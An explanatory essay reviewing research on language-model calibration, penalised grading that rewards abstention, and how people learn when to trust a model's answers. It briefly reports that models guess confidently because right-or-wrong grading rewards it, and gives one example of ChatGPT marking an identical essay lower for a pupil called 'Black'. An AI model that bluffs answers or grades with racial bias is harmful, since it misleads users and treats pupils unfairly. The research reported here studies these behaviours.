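Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured the change in four families of small open models with published intermediate versions. After fine-tuning on good replies, these models are trained to make the kinds of reply people prefer more likely. During this later stage, the gap between average confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions grew by 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. After Moon fitted a temperature to each version, the calibration error was about the same before and after the stage. The models' confidence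 still separated better answers from worse ones about as well as before, and mainly the scale of the probabilities had shifted.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining. For example, guessing a birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point, while answering "I don't know" earns none. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. They argue that developers who want high scores will produce models that guess.

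LLMBase's *OpenAI language models hallucinate due to evaluation incentives research shows* reports OpenAI's results for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns of the table are new calculations of the score per 100 questions, with either one or three points deducted for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
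| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 | −56 |

Under ordinary grading, o4-mini scores slightly higher, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Any substantial penalty for wrong answers puts it behind the other model. With either penalty, both models score below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining from every question. However, either might have abstained more if the prompt had stated the penalty.

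Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the question, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An abstention earns nothing and a right answer earns one point. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score from answering by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering is therefore worthwhile exactly when p is above t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For t = 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the September 2025 version of the paper gives 2. With a penalty of 2, answering would already be worthwhile at a confidence of 67%.

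Some school examinations have long worked this way, including earlier versions of the American SAT. The proposal is new in stating the threshold openly and applying it to the main tests that developers compete on. The researchers argue that a separate hallucination test would do little if dozens of more prominent ones still rewarded guesses.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is a peer-reviewed version of the argument, published in *Nature*. Moon describes its rule as giving 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. This is the same rule on a different scale, since subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t).

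The 2025 paper shows that current grading favours guessing, but it does not train a model under both kinds of grading to measure the effect. Hallucinations could also persist for other reasons, such as the difficulty of identifying which answers are likely to be wrong.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The *Nature* paper includes a test of four leading models, and its published code runs them on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. According to Moon, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored below a program that always abstains, evidently because they answered far too often.

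Moon's own experiments are the most detailed reply so far, although they cover only small open models. The main group was twelve model versions from the four families, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon asked them 500 short factual questions under the new rule, with and without an extra line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". For comparison, Moon also applied the threshold from outside the models. Moon made each model answer every question, then asked it whether its answer was correct. Moon converted that reply into a calibrated probability, using questions with known answers, and kept the model's answer only if the probability was above t.

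| Threshold | Abstained, rule alone (%) | Abstained, rule and extra line (%) | Abstained, threshold applied from outside (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 | 93 | 54 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 91 | 83 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 92 | 96 |

The extra line had a very large effect, but changing the threshold had almost none. With the rule alone, the models abstained slightly less as the penalty for a mistake rose. Some versions repeatedly declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which a model applying the rule to a fixed estimate of its chance of being right would not do. In the worst version, this happened on 40% of the questions. A tester who saw only the 91% might have concluded that the models were following the rule carefully.

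The models may not have had an accurate estimate of how likely they were to be right, so Moon gave them the probability, for instance by stating that a candidate answer had a 70% chance of being correct. The rule then requires an answer at t = 0.5 and an abstention at t = 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the twelve versions averaged 0.04. Two larger models scored 0.46 and 0.31, but their decisions about their own answers still barely changed with the threshold.

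Training helped only partly. Moon trained one model to answer or abstain correctly at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at other thresholds. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions it answered at 0.75 from 1% to over 90%. The model seems to have learned to abstain in response to particular wording, much as an image network can learn the background instead of the bird. Moon also cites a 2025 study by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models each trained for one fixed penalty did well at high penalties, while a single model given the penalty in its instructions responded weakly to it. So rewarding abstention in training can change behaviour, but a rule that works at any stated threshold appears harder to learn.

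Applying the threshold from outside worked better, at least on questions like those used to calibrate it. At t = 0.5 it kept 46% of the answers, and 71% of these were right. Moon then calibrated it on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and used it on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. There it kept too many answers, and at t = 0.75 it scored worse than always abstaining. The conversion from a model's self-assessment to a probability depends on the training distribution, as a temperature does.

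### How well people judge their own certainty

People aren't well calibrated by default either. In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people general-knowledge questions and how likely each of their answers was to be right. Answers that people called certain were wrong roughly a fifth of the time. In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), Alpert and Raiffa asked people for ranges they were 98% sure contained an unknown quantity. About 43% of the true values fell outside those ranges, instead of the expected 2%. Feedback reduced this overconfidence but didn't eliminate it.

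Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in 1977 that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The choice of questions also matters. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting argued in *Probabilistic Mental Models* (1991) that researchers had favoured questions with surprising answers. In their own study, which asked people which of two randomly drawn German cities was larger, overconfidence almost disappeared. A rule of thumb such as "the city with the famous football team is larger" works for most pairs of cities but fails on pairs chosen because they are misleading. Something similar happens when a calibrated classifier is given cases from a different distribution.

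Some experts estimate probabilities very well. Murphy and Winkler reported in 1977 that when American weather forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained about 30% of the time. Forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day and soon learn whether they were right, which gives them something like a stream of labelled examples. A doctor who judges a mole harmless and sends the patient home may never find out whether that was correct.

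None of these experiments gave people and current models the same questions, so they can't show which is better calibrated overall. The small models Moon tested reported near-total confidence in almost everything, but got only 35% to 61% of questions right when they had to answer every one. That looks worse than the general-knowledge results for people, but many of Moon's questions were obscure, and people are also most overconfident on hard questions.

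## Language models that fail easy questions and answer hard ones

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier on Security, January 2025) that language models' errors are scattered almost evenly over all topics. They say a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats, a mistake almost no person would make. People's errors cluster at the edge of what they know. Someone who gets one calculus question wrong will probably get others wrong too, and will often say "I don't know". Models, according to the essay, are as confident when they are wrong as when they are right.

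If this is true, it weakens many familiar safeguards. Hospitals count surgical instruments after an operation because they know people sometimes leave one behind, but nobody can set up a similar check for mistakes that could occur anywhere. The essay gives examples rather than measurements, but other studies make it possible to test its claims.

### Why probable answers are easier

The first stage of training teaches a language model to predict each word in a text from the words before it, which is called autoregression. Most of the text comes from the internet. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that this training affects a model's errors even when people use the model for something else, such as arithmetic. The paper compares the effect to human back pain, which is common partly because our spines evolved in animals that walked on four legs.

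They predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity. They also predicted higher accuracy when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference.

In one test, GPT-4 had to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence had a shift of 12, it answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A person who can decode one can decode the other, and would probably notice that the second answer doesn't match the letters.

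Arithmetic showed the same pattern. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. But when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

The table shows some of GPT-4's average results.

| Task | What varied | Accuracy, more probable version (%) | Accuracy, less probable version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | The correct answer | 51 | 13 |
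| Reverse the order of words | The correct answer | 97 | 53 |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The variant of Pig Latin | 42 | 23 |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | The sentence to encode | 21 | 11 |

McCoy and colleagues chose these tasks because they expected the models to struggle with them, so the figures don't show how often GPT-4 failed in ordinary use. The differences within each row are the important result. The models are now old, and McCoy and colleagues analysed only the effect of text prediction, not later training.

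A simple calculation shows why a model trained to predict text would behave this way. Suppose a model has to count 29 letters, and its internal count is unreliable. The count it arrives at is three times as likely to come from 29 letters as from 30, but the number 30 is five times as common in the training text. Bayes' rule multiplies the two ratios:

odds of 29 against 30 = 3/1 × 1/5 = 3/5

If these are the only two candidates, the prediction with the lowest expected loss gives 30 a probability of 5/8, or 62.5%. The model answers 30, which is wrong here but would be the better guess on average over the training text. If the count were reliable enough to favour 29 by 99 to 1, the odds for 29 would be 99 to 5, a probability of 95%.

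The frequency of an answer therefore matters most when the model's own calculation is uncertain. This suggests that making the calculation more reliable, for example by having the model write out the steps, should reduce the effect, and that the effect will remain on tasks the model still does poorly.

GPT-4 made this mistake in one of the paper's examples. It counted 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 when there were 29.

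### Tokens and letter counting

Counting letters is also hard for a language model because it doesn't receive text as letters. A program called a tokeniser first divides the text into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words, and replaces each with a number.

Byte pair encoding, a common method for choosing the tokens, starts with single characters. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large collection of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. If "h" often follows "t", "th" becomes a token, and later "th" and "e" may combine to form "the". Common words usually end up as one token, while rare words and misspellings are split into several.

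Suppose a tokeniser divides "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", and gives them the numbers 412, 77 and 9030. Someone asks how many times the letter r appears. A person can look at the word and count three, but the model receives only the numbers, and 9030 doesn't show that "berry" contains two. The model has to learn the spelling of each token from other text, such as spelling lessons or lists of rhymes. A person who had learned English only by ear would have a similar problem.

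Writing a word with spaces between its letters usually gives each letter its own token, so the model only has to count them. A reasoning model, which generates intermediate steps before its answer, can spell the word out first. The difficulty comes largely from the form of the input, so failing to count the letters in a word is weak evidence about a model's ability to do harder tasks.

Tokenisation may also make unusual spellings harder for language models to interpret. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, analysed studies in which language models marked schoolchildren's short answers. A teacher can easily read "imedately" as "immediately", but a tokeniser may split it into pieces that seldom occur together in the training text.

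Hardy suggests that a tokeniser with a small vocabulary breaks such words into too many fragments, while one with a very large vocabulary includes tokens that rarely appeared in the model's training data. The analysis found some sign that medium-sized vocabularies work best, but the effect was barely distinguishable from zero in the main version, and four of the seven versions showed no detectable effect.

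### Comparing quiz players with GPT-4o

Looking for kinds of question that models get wrong more often is a direct way to test whether their errors are scattered. Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, compared models with the players of a Japanese quiz app on 3,968 questions. GPT-4o answered 95.0% correctly and the players 41.6%. This gap greatly exaggerates the difference in knowledge, because players compete to answer first and often answer before seeing the whole question. When the researchers gave GPT-4o only the first quarter of each question, its accuracy fell to 44.2%.

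GPT-4o still failed on some questions that most players got right. One asked for the portable light used in camping whose name comes from the Ancient Greek word for "torch". The answer is "lantern", which 67% of players gave, but GPT-4o often answered "torch".

These failures were unevenly spread. The researchers divided the questions by whether the answer has its own article in the Japanese Wikipedia, only redirects to another article, or has no entry.

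| Wikipedia entry for the answer | Questions | GPT-4o wrong (%) | Players right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own article | 3,042 | 3.4 | 41.9 |
| Redirect only | 486 | 7.8 | 41.1 |
| None | 440 | 12.7 | 40.5 |

GPT-4o's error rate was nearly four times as high for answers without an entry as for answers with one, while the players' accuracy hardly changed. The marking could explain part of this difference, because answers without an entry have more alternative spellings, and the researchers used GPT-4o itself to decide which spellings to accept. But there was also a gap between answers with an article and those with only a redirect, and two other models' error rates followed the same order.

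Sugiura and colleagues also concluded that models find questions with numerical answers harder than people do. Answering one can require several facts at once, as when counting how many of the 50 US states have a coastline. GPT-4o answered 92.2% of the 141 numerical-answer questions correctly, making only about four more errors than its overall error rate would produce. The difference could easily be chance, although the two weaker models also did worse on these questions than on the full set.

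The model's errors clustered on questions whose answers are rare in the training text. A quiz player would have no reason to notice this pattern, and to someone who sorts questions into history, sport and science, the errors could easily look random.

### Puzzles that nobody solved

In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) gave 200 Dutch word puzzles to native speakers and a range of language models, including a much newer model. Each puzzle has three clues to a single word. In one puzzle, the clues describe a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession. The answer is *advocaat*, which is the coach's surname, a drink similar to eggnog and the Dutch word for a lawyer.

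Three people attempted each puzzle, and 54.0% of their answers were right. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in 2026, scored 88.8% at its highest reasoning setting. The next table groups the puzzles by how many of the three people solved each one.

| People who solved it | Puzzles | GPT-4.1 (%) | Sol, no reasoning (%) | Sol, most reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 31.4 | 46.5 | 72.5 |
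| One | 47 | 50.0 | 63.5 | 90.4 |
| Two | 53 | 68.6 | 75.8 | 93.4 |
| All three | 57 | 78.9 | 87.4 | 95.3 |

All three columns rise with human success, so puzzles that were hard for people tended to be hard for these models. But Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles that all three people missed. Van Noord and Voors looked at these puzzles and found no single explanation for this. They thought Sol was better at producing and checking possible answers.

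The table also shows how far Sol's errors overlap with people's. Multiplying the number of puzzles in each group by Sol's error rate gives about 11.8, 4.5, 3.5 and 2.7 errors, or 22.5 in total. More than half of Sol's errors therefore fall on the 43 puzzles that nobody solved. On the puzzles that Sol got wrong, the share of human answers that were right is

(4.5 × 1/3 + 3.5 × 2/3 + 2.7 × 1) / 22.5 = 0.29

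People were right 54% of the time overall but only 29% of the time on puzzles that Sol failed. If their errors were unrelated to Sol's, the two figures would be about equal. On puzzles that GPT-4.1 failed, people were right 38% of the time, so Sol's remaining errors were more concentrated on puzzles that people also found hard.

Luck makes these groups less distinct than they look. If every puzzle were equally hard, each person would miss any given puzzle with probability 0.46, and all three would miss it with probability 0.46³, or about 10%, which is about 19 of the 200 puzzles. So some of the 43 puzzles that nobody solved are probably of ordinary difficulty, and other people might have solved them.

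Sol may also have had an advantage because the puzzles came from Dutch Wikipedia, which was probably in its training data. A simple search program with access to the Wikipedia descriptions found the right word among 2,087 candidates for 69.0% of the puzzles. Training on Wikipedia may help explain how Sol solved puzzles that three people could not solve. But it is evidently not enough for a high score, since no model with publicly available parameters scored above 39.3%.

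Some of the shared difficulty came from how common the answer was. The correlation between the answer's frequency in Dutch newspapers and success on the puzzle was 0.45 for the models and 0.34 for people. People also find rare words harder to think of, so an effect of text frequency doesn't always distinguish models from people.

### Correlations from other tasks

Two other studies measured shared difficulty with Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. With n items, it is

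ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose people rank five tasks from easiest to hardest as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a model's results rank them as 3, 2, 1, 5, 4. The differences are 2, 0, 2, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 10, and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. Both rankings have the same two tasks as the hardest, but the model's ranking reverses the order of those two and of the three easier tasks.

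*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people with nine language models on tasks such as classifying comments, judging how similar two sentences are, and ranking documents by relevance to a search. Across 19 combinations of task and language, the correlation between human and model scores was 0.52. With so few combinations, the standard approximate formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.8.

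Even the 0.52 is hard to interpret as shared difficulty, because different kinds of task used different scoring methods. If one method tends to give high numbers, both people and models will seem to find those tasks easy. Unclear labels could similarly lower the scores of both people and models on the same task.

The clearest difference was in ordering documents, where people scored 88.3% and the best language model 78.0%. People agreed well with each other on this task, so vague instructions are unlikely to explain the gap. But specialised models that turn text into lists of numbers for comparison scored up to 94.8%, so the task isn't inherently hard for machines.

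Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RIDE*, gave 35 language models 2,000 mathematics questions that already had difficulty ratings on a scale developed for mathematics competitions. The correlation between a rating and the models' average accuracy at that rating was −0.52. Accuracy tended to fall as rated difficulty rose, so here too the ratings partly matched how difficult the questions were for the models.

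This figure compares whole groups of questions. For individual questions, the correlation between the rating and the models' error rate was only 0.34, so the rating is a poor guide to whether a model will fail a given question. All the questions came from a collection of difficult problems, and a wider range that included simple sums would probably have produced a higher correlation. It is also uncertain how well the ratings reflect human difficulty, because a language model can assign them by following the competition scale, without anyone measuring how people perform on the questions.

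Hardy's analysis of 890 results on marking schoolchildren's answers is the strongest evidence that models and people don't find the same questions difficult. It measured how closely models agreed with human markers, counting a two-point disagreement four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Models did no better on questions where human markers agreed closely with each other, and some of the questions that were easiest for people to mark were among the hardest for models.

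However, all 890 results concern the same ten exam questions, so there were only ten levels of human agreement to compare. The estimated effect was zero, but its 95% interval ran from −0.27 to 0.28, so there could be a modest relationship in either direction. Disagreement between markers may also reflect a vague marking scheme rather than a difficult judgement.

Models did consistently worse on reading questions than on science questions. Reading questions require a marker to decide whether a child has understood a passage. GPT-style models also did worse than models that process text in both directions. Hardy attributes this to training on text prediction, which favours fluent wording over a stable judgement of meaning. The result fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, because the two kinds of model differ in other ways.

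Questions that people find hard are usually harder for language models too, but a question's difficulty for people doesn't reliably predict whether a model will answer it correctly. Schneier and Sanders were right that a person's sense of what is easy can be misleading, but models' errors do have some pattern.

### Whether models admit that they don't know

The Dutch puzzles support the essay's claim about admitted ignorance better. Van Noord and Voors sorted the wrong answers of several models and of the highest-scoring person who attempted all 200 puzzles.

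| Type of answer | Person | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fietje 2, a small Dutch model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left blank | 47 | 7 | 1 |
| Fits two clues | 16 | 13 | 35 |
| Fits one clue | 15 | 3 | 90 |
| Repeats part of a clue | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| Fits no clue | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Wrong form of the right word | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Also correct, accepted later | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 79 | 28 | 188 |

The person left 47 of these 79 puzzles blank because no answer seemed good enough. Sol left seven blank because it reached its token limit before giving an answer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sol, whose instructions asked for only one word. As described earlier, both the instructions and the grading method affect how often a model abstains.

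The same table is evidence against the claim that models' mistakes are especially strange. When Sol gave a wrong word, it nearly always fitted at least one of the clues, and usually two. The person's wrong answers were much the same. Fietje 2 made the sort of errors the essay describes, such as repeating a clue or naming something unrelated. Bizarre mistakes may therefore be more typical of weak models, at least on this task.

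### Errors that resemble human ones

Schneier and Sanders point out that some odd behaviour in language models has a human equivalent. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, as pollsters know it can change a person's. Models sometimes name a familiar place such as America when the right answer is more obscure, much as people tend to say the first thing that comes to mind. Some models are also better at retrieving information from the beginning and end of a long document than from the middle.

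But models and people can share a similar weakness to very different degrees. Hardy cites earlier studies in which small changes to the text altered a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Hardy also cites a 2024 study by Tjuatja and colleagues, which found that models do not respond to wording the way people do. Even adding one or two spaces before or after a prompt, which changes the tokens but not the meaning, led a model to write very different documents.

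Text prediction could also produce a well-known human error in logic. Many people accept the argument "all birds lay eggs, ostriches lay eggs, therefore ostriches are birds" because its conclusion is true, even though the reasoning is invalid. Replacing "ostriches" with "turtles" makes the flaw obvious.

A believable conclusion is usually also probable text. If a model can't reliably work out from the logic whether an argument is valid, the effect that McCoy and colleagues describe would push it towards accepting the first argument and rejecting the second. It would then make the same mistake as a person, but the cause would be how often people write such sentences rather than a belief about ostriches.

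Models can learn prejudice from human writing in a similar way. In one of Hardy's examples, ChatGPT marked the same essay twice, using prompts that differed only in whether the pupil was called "White" or "Black". It gave the "White" pupil one point out of two and the "Black" pupil none. A single pair of answers can't show how often this happens, since a chatbot may give different marks even when the prompt stays the same. But the example shows why an error that resembles a human one isn't necessarily safer, since a marker with the same prejudice would see nothing wrong with either score.

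### Which simple failures remain

Rewording a problem used to reliably make language models fail. Li and colleagues trained a model to rewrite mathematics questions to make them harder for other models. They used it on two sets of competition questions, 30 from AIME and 40 from AMC.

| Model | AIME, original (%) | AIME, rewritten (%) | AMC, original (%) | AMC, rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
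| GPT-3.5 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 55.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23.3 | 6.7 | 47.5 | 35.0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 53.3 | 36.7 | 87.5 | 82.5 |
| GPT-5 | 93.3 | 86.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The strongest models lost little or no accuracy. GPT-5's drop on AIME amounts to two questions. Many of the rewritten questions also needed extra steps or had new conditions, so the change in wording didn't necessarily cause the lower scores.

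Li and colleagues therefore looked separately at rewrites that changed only the wording, added irrelevant information or replaced numbers. One rewrite added the symbols L and R for the two groups in a question about left-handed and right-handed table tennis players, without changing the problem or its answer. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, solved the original but not the new version. Across ten models, accuracy on the easiest questions fell from 80.0% to 68.6% after such changes. The researchers assumed, but did not test, that people would find both versions equally hard.

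Models have improved similarly on the Dutch puzzles. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, failed about 12 of the 57 easy puzzles, meaning those that all three people had solved. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 7 of them without reasoning and about 3 with the most reasoning.

Models that reason for longer can also get stuck in a loop. Van Noord and Voors found that when Sol and a smaller version, Luna, ran out of tokens, they had mostly been going through the same few words over and over. Luna left 17 puzzles blank because of this. A person stuck in this way would normally notice and give up.

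## How people judge when to trust a model

Most people who use a model have no test results to consult. They see some of its answers, notice which ones are right, and infer what else it can do. This is hard to do well because how difficult a question is for people doesn't reliably predict whether a language model will answer it correctly.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude about how likely a model is to be right. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on the model's answer. Trustworthiness is a property of the model, and depends on how often its answers are right and in which cases. A doctor can distrust a program and still follow it because she has no time to check its answer.

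Researchers who study automation call it misuse when people rely on a system where it fails, and disuse when they reject one that would have helped. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for about a day before the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have improved their work.

Reliance is appropriate when a person accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice:

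| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

The share of a model's advice that someone accepts is a poor measure of how well they judge when to trust it. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and two people each accept its advice 80 times. One accepts the 80 right answers. The other chooses at random, so accepts about 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and rejects about 16 right ones.

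### From one answer to the next

Among people, getting a hard question right is good evidence that someone will get an easy one right. Suppose half the applicants for a job are well trained. They get a hard question right 80% of the time and an easy one 98% of the time, while the other applicants get them right 10% and 60% of the time. Before answering any questions, an applicant picked at random has a 79% chance of getting the easy one right. After a correct answer to the hard question, the probability that the applicant is well trained rises from 0.5 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89, and the chance of getting the easy question right rises to 94%.

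This works because training affects both answers. If a model's success on the hard question is unrelated to its success on the easy one, a right answer to the hard question should leave the estimate for the easy one at 79%.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make this inference about language models. Participants in an online survey estimated the chance that an unnamed model would get a question right. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks that included law, mathematics and puzzles designed to be hard for language models.

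For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change them. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict from the text when people would revise. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the model's first answer was right. People's inferences therefore follow a pattern that depends on what the questions are about.

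BERT's predictions also suggest that people are more likely to revise their view of a model after a wrong answer than after a right one. On average, BERT predicted a 46% chance of revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change people's view of whether the model could answer a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to.

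### Why a more capable model can do worse in use

Vafa and colleagues describe two imaginary models. One can answer only arithmetic questions, while the other can also answer questions on multivariable calculus but not on single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user who sees the second model solve multivariable problems will probably trust it with all of mathematics.

Suppose there are 100 arithmetic questions and 50 questions on each of the two kinds of calculus. Someone who uses the first model only for arithmetic gets 100 right answers. Someone who uses the second model for everything gets 150 right answers and 50 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, the second person is worse off, even though the second model can do everything the first can.

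To look for this effect in existing models, Vafa and colleagues compared people's predicted estimates with the models' actual answers. If b is the estimate that a model will be right, the score for one question is

b if the model is right, and α(1 − b) if it is wrong

They averaged this over 500 sampled pairs of questions and divided the result by the highest possible value. A larger α puts more weight on questions the model gets wrong. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when its chance of being right is at least α/(1 + α), so the threshold is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. The table shows four of the eight models.

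| Model | Threshold 50% | Threshold 90% | Threshold 95% | Threshold 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at the 50% threshold and lowest at 99%. Vafa and colleagues concluded that people become overconfident about the largest models, which matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

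But the reversal is very small. With α = 99, nearly all of the score comes from questions the model gets wrong, so the score is roughly one minus the average estimate there. People would give GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on the questions it gets wrong, and Alpaca about 61%. With 500 sampled pairs, that difference could be chance. These estimates are also BERT's predictions of what people would say, not people's own answers. The score measures beliefs rather than decisions, and someone who required 99% certainty would seldom act on an estimate near 62%. The imaginary models show that a more capable model can do worse in use, but these figures are weak evidence that GPT-4 did.

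Some individual mistakes in the survey are clearer. People who saw a right answer to a question about players swapping positions in a football team became more confident of a right answer to an almost identically worded question, which Llama-2 (70B) got wrong. Seeing a right answer about Hume's moral philosophy also made people more confident about a simple question on which of two actions was wrong, and the model got that question wrong too.

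### Learning where a model fails

People who use one model for a long time can learn from many of its answers. *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) examines how well people learn a model's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong.

In their online game, workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. A program called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Workers could instead press a button that always gave the right answer but earned nothing. If Marvin is right with probability p, accepting its advice earns an average of

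4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16

This is zero when p is 0.8, so with a version of Marvin that was right 80% of the time, workers could make money only by learning which objects it got wrong. The correct labels were random, so nobody could learn to do the task itself.

When Marvin failed on all small circles and nothing else, one worker first learned to reject its advice on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. After another mistake with a red one, the worker rejected its advice on small circles of every colour. Across the experiments, people did better when a simple rule described the errors than when the rule had two alternatives, such as "red squares or small circles". They also generally did worse when the objects had more visible features.

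Random exceptions made learning harder. Workers still improved with practice when Marvin sometimes succeeded on objects inside the error region but never failed on those outside it. When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects inside the region and 15% of those outside, the share of workers who chose the best action stayed near 50%. This may be partly because accepting advice outside the region now earned only 20 × 0.85 − 16 = 1 cent on average, so workers had little to gain by learning the rule. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, so the results may make learning look easier than it is.

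Errors can look random because people and models use different information, as with GPT-4o's mistakes in the Japanese quiz. Bansal and colleagues recommend choosing models whose errors follow simple, consistent rules, even if those models are slightly less accurate. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared how different error patterns affect human–AI teams.

### Updates that move the errors

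When developers update a model, what a user has learned about where it fails can become out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that predicts which patients will return to hospital. A doctor has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developers then replace it with a version that is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but makes its errors on elderly patients. She doesn't know this, so she accepts advice that she should now check.

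The researchers tested this in the Marvin game. Halfway through 150 rounds, they raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the update only removed errors. If Marvin had failed on blue squares, for example, it might now fail only on small blue squares. These workers earned more than workers whose Marvin never changed. For others, the update also introduced new errors, and they earned less than workers who kept the old, less accurate version.

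Bansal and colleagues use a compatibility score to compare two versions of a model. The score is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. They measured it for models that predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, training the old version on 200 examples and the new one on 5,000. The new version was always better at ranking cases by risk, but the compatibility scores were low, ranging from 0.40 to 0.76.

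The lowest score, for a model of hospital deaths, should be read with some caution. If the old version had been right in 80% of cases, a score of 0.40 would mean the new version was right in at most 52% (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2). At least one version must therefore have made many errors at the threshold used, and a measure of ranking doesn't show those errors. The increase from 200 to 5,000 training examples is probably also larger than in most updates.

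The underlying problem is still general, because ordinary training takes no account of which cases an earlier version got right. The researchers' remedy is to add a penalty for new errors:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss, counted only where the old version was right)

Training gives a weight of 1 + λ to examples that the old version got right and a weight of 1 to the others. A moderate λ made the updates more compatible and reduced performance only a little, but high compatibility could require a larger loss of performance.

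### Losing trust after a mistake

Many people abandon a model after seeing it make mistakes, even when the alternative is worse. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed this in five studies. Participants predicted how well business students had done, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. In most of the studies, some first saw a statistical model's forecasts alongside the true results, some saw a person's (usually their own), some saw both and some saw neither. All of them then chose whether the model's forecasts or the person's would determine their bonus.

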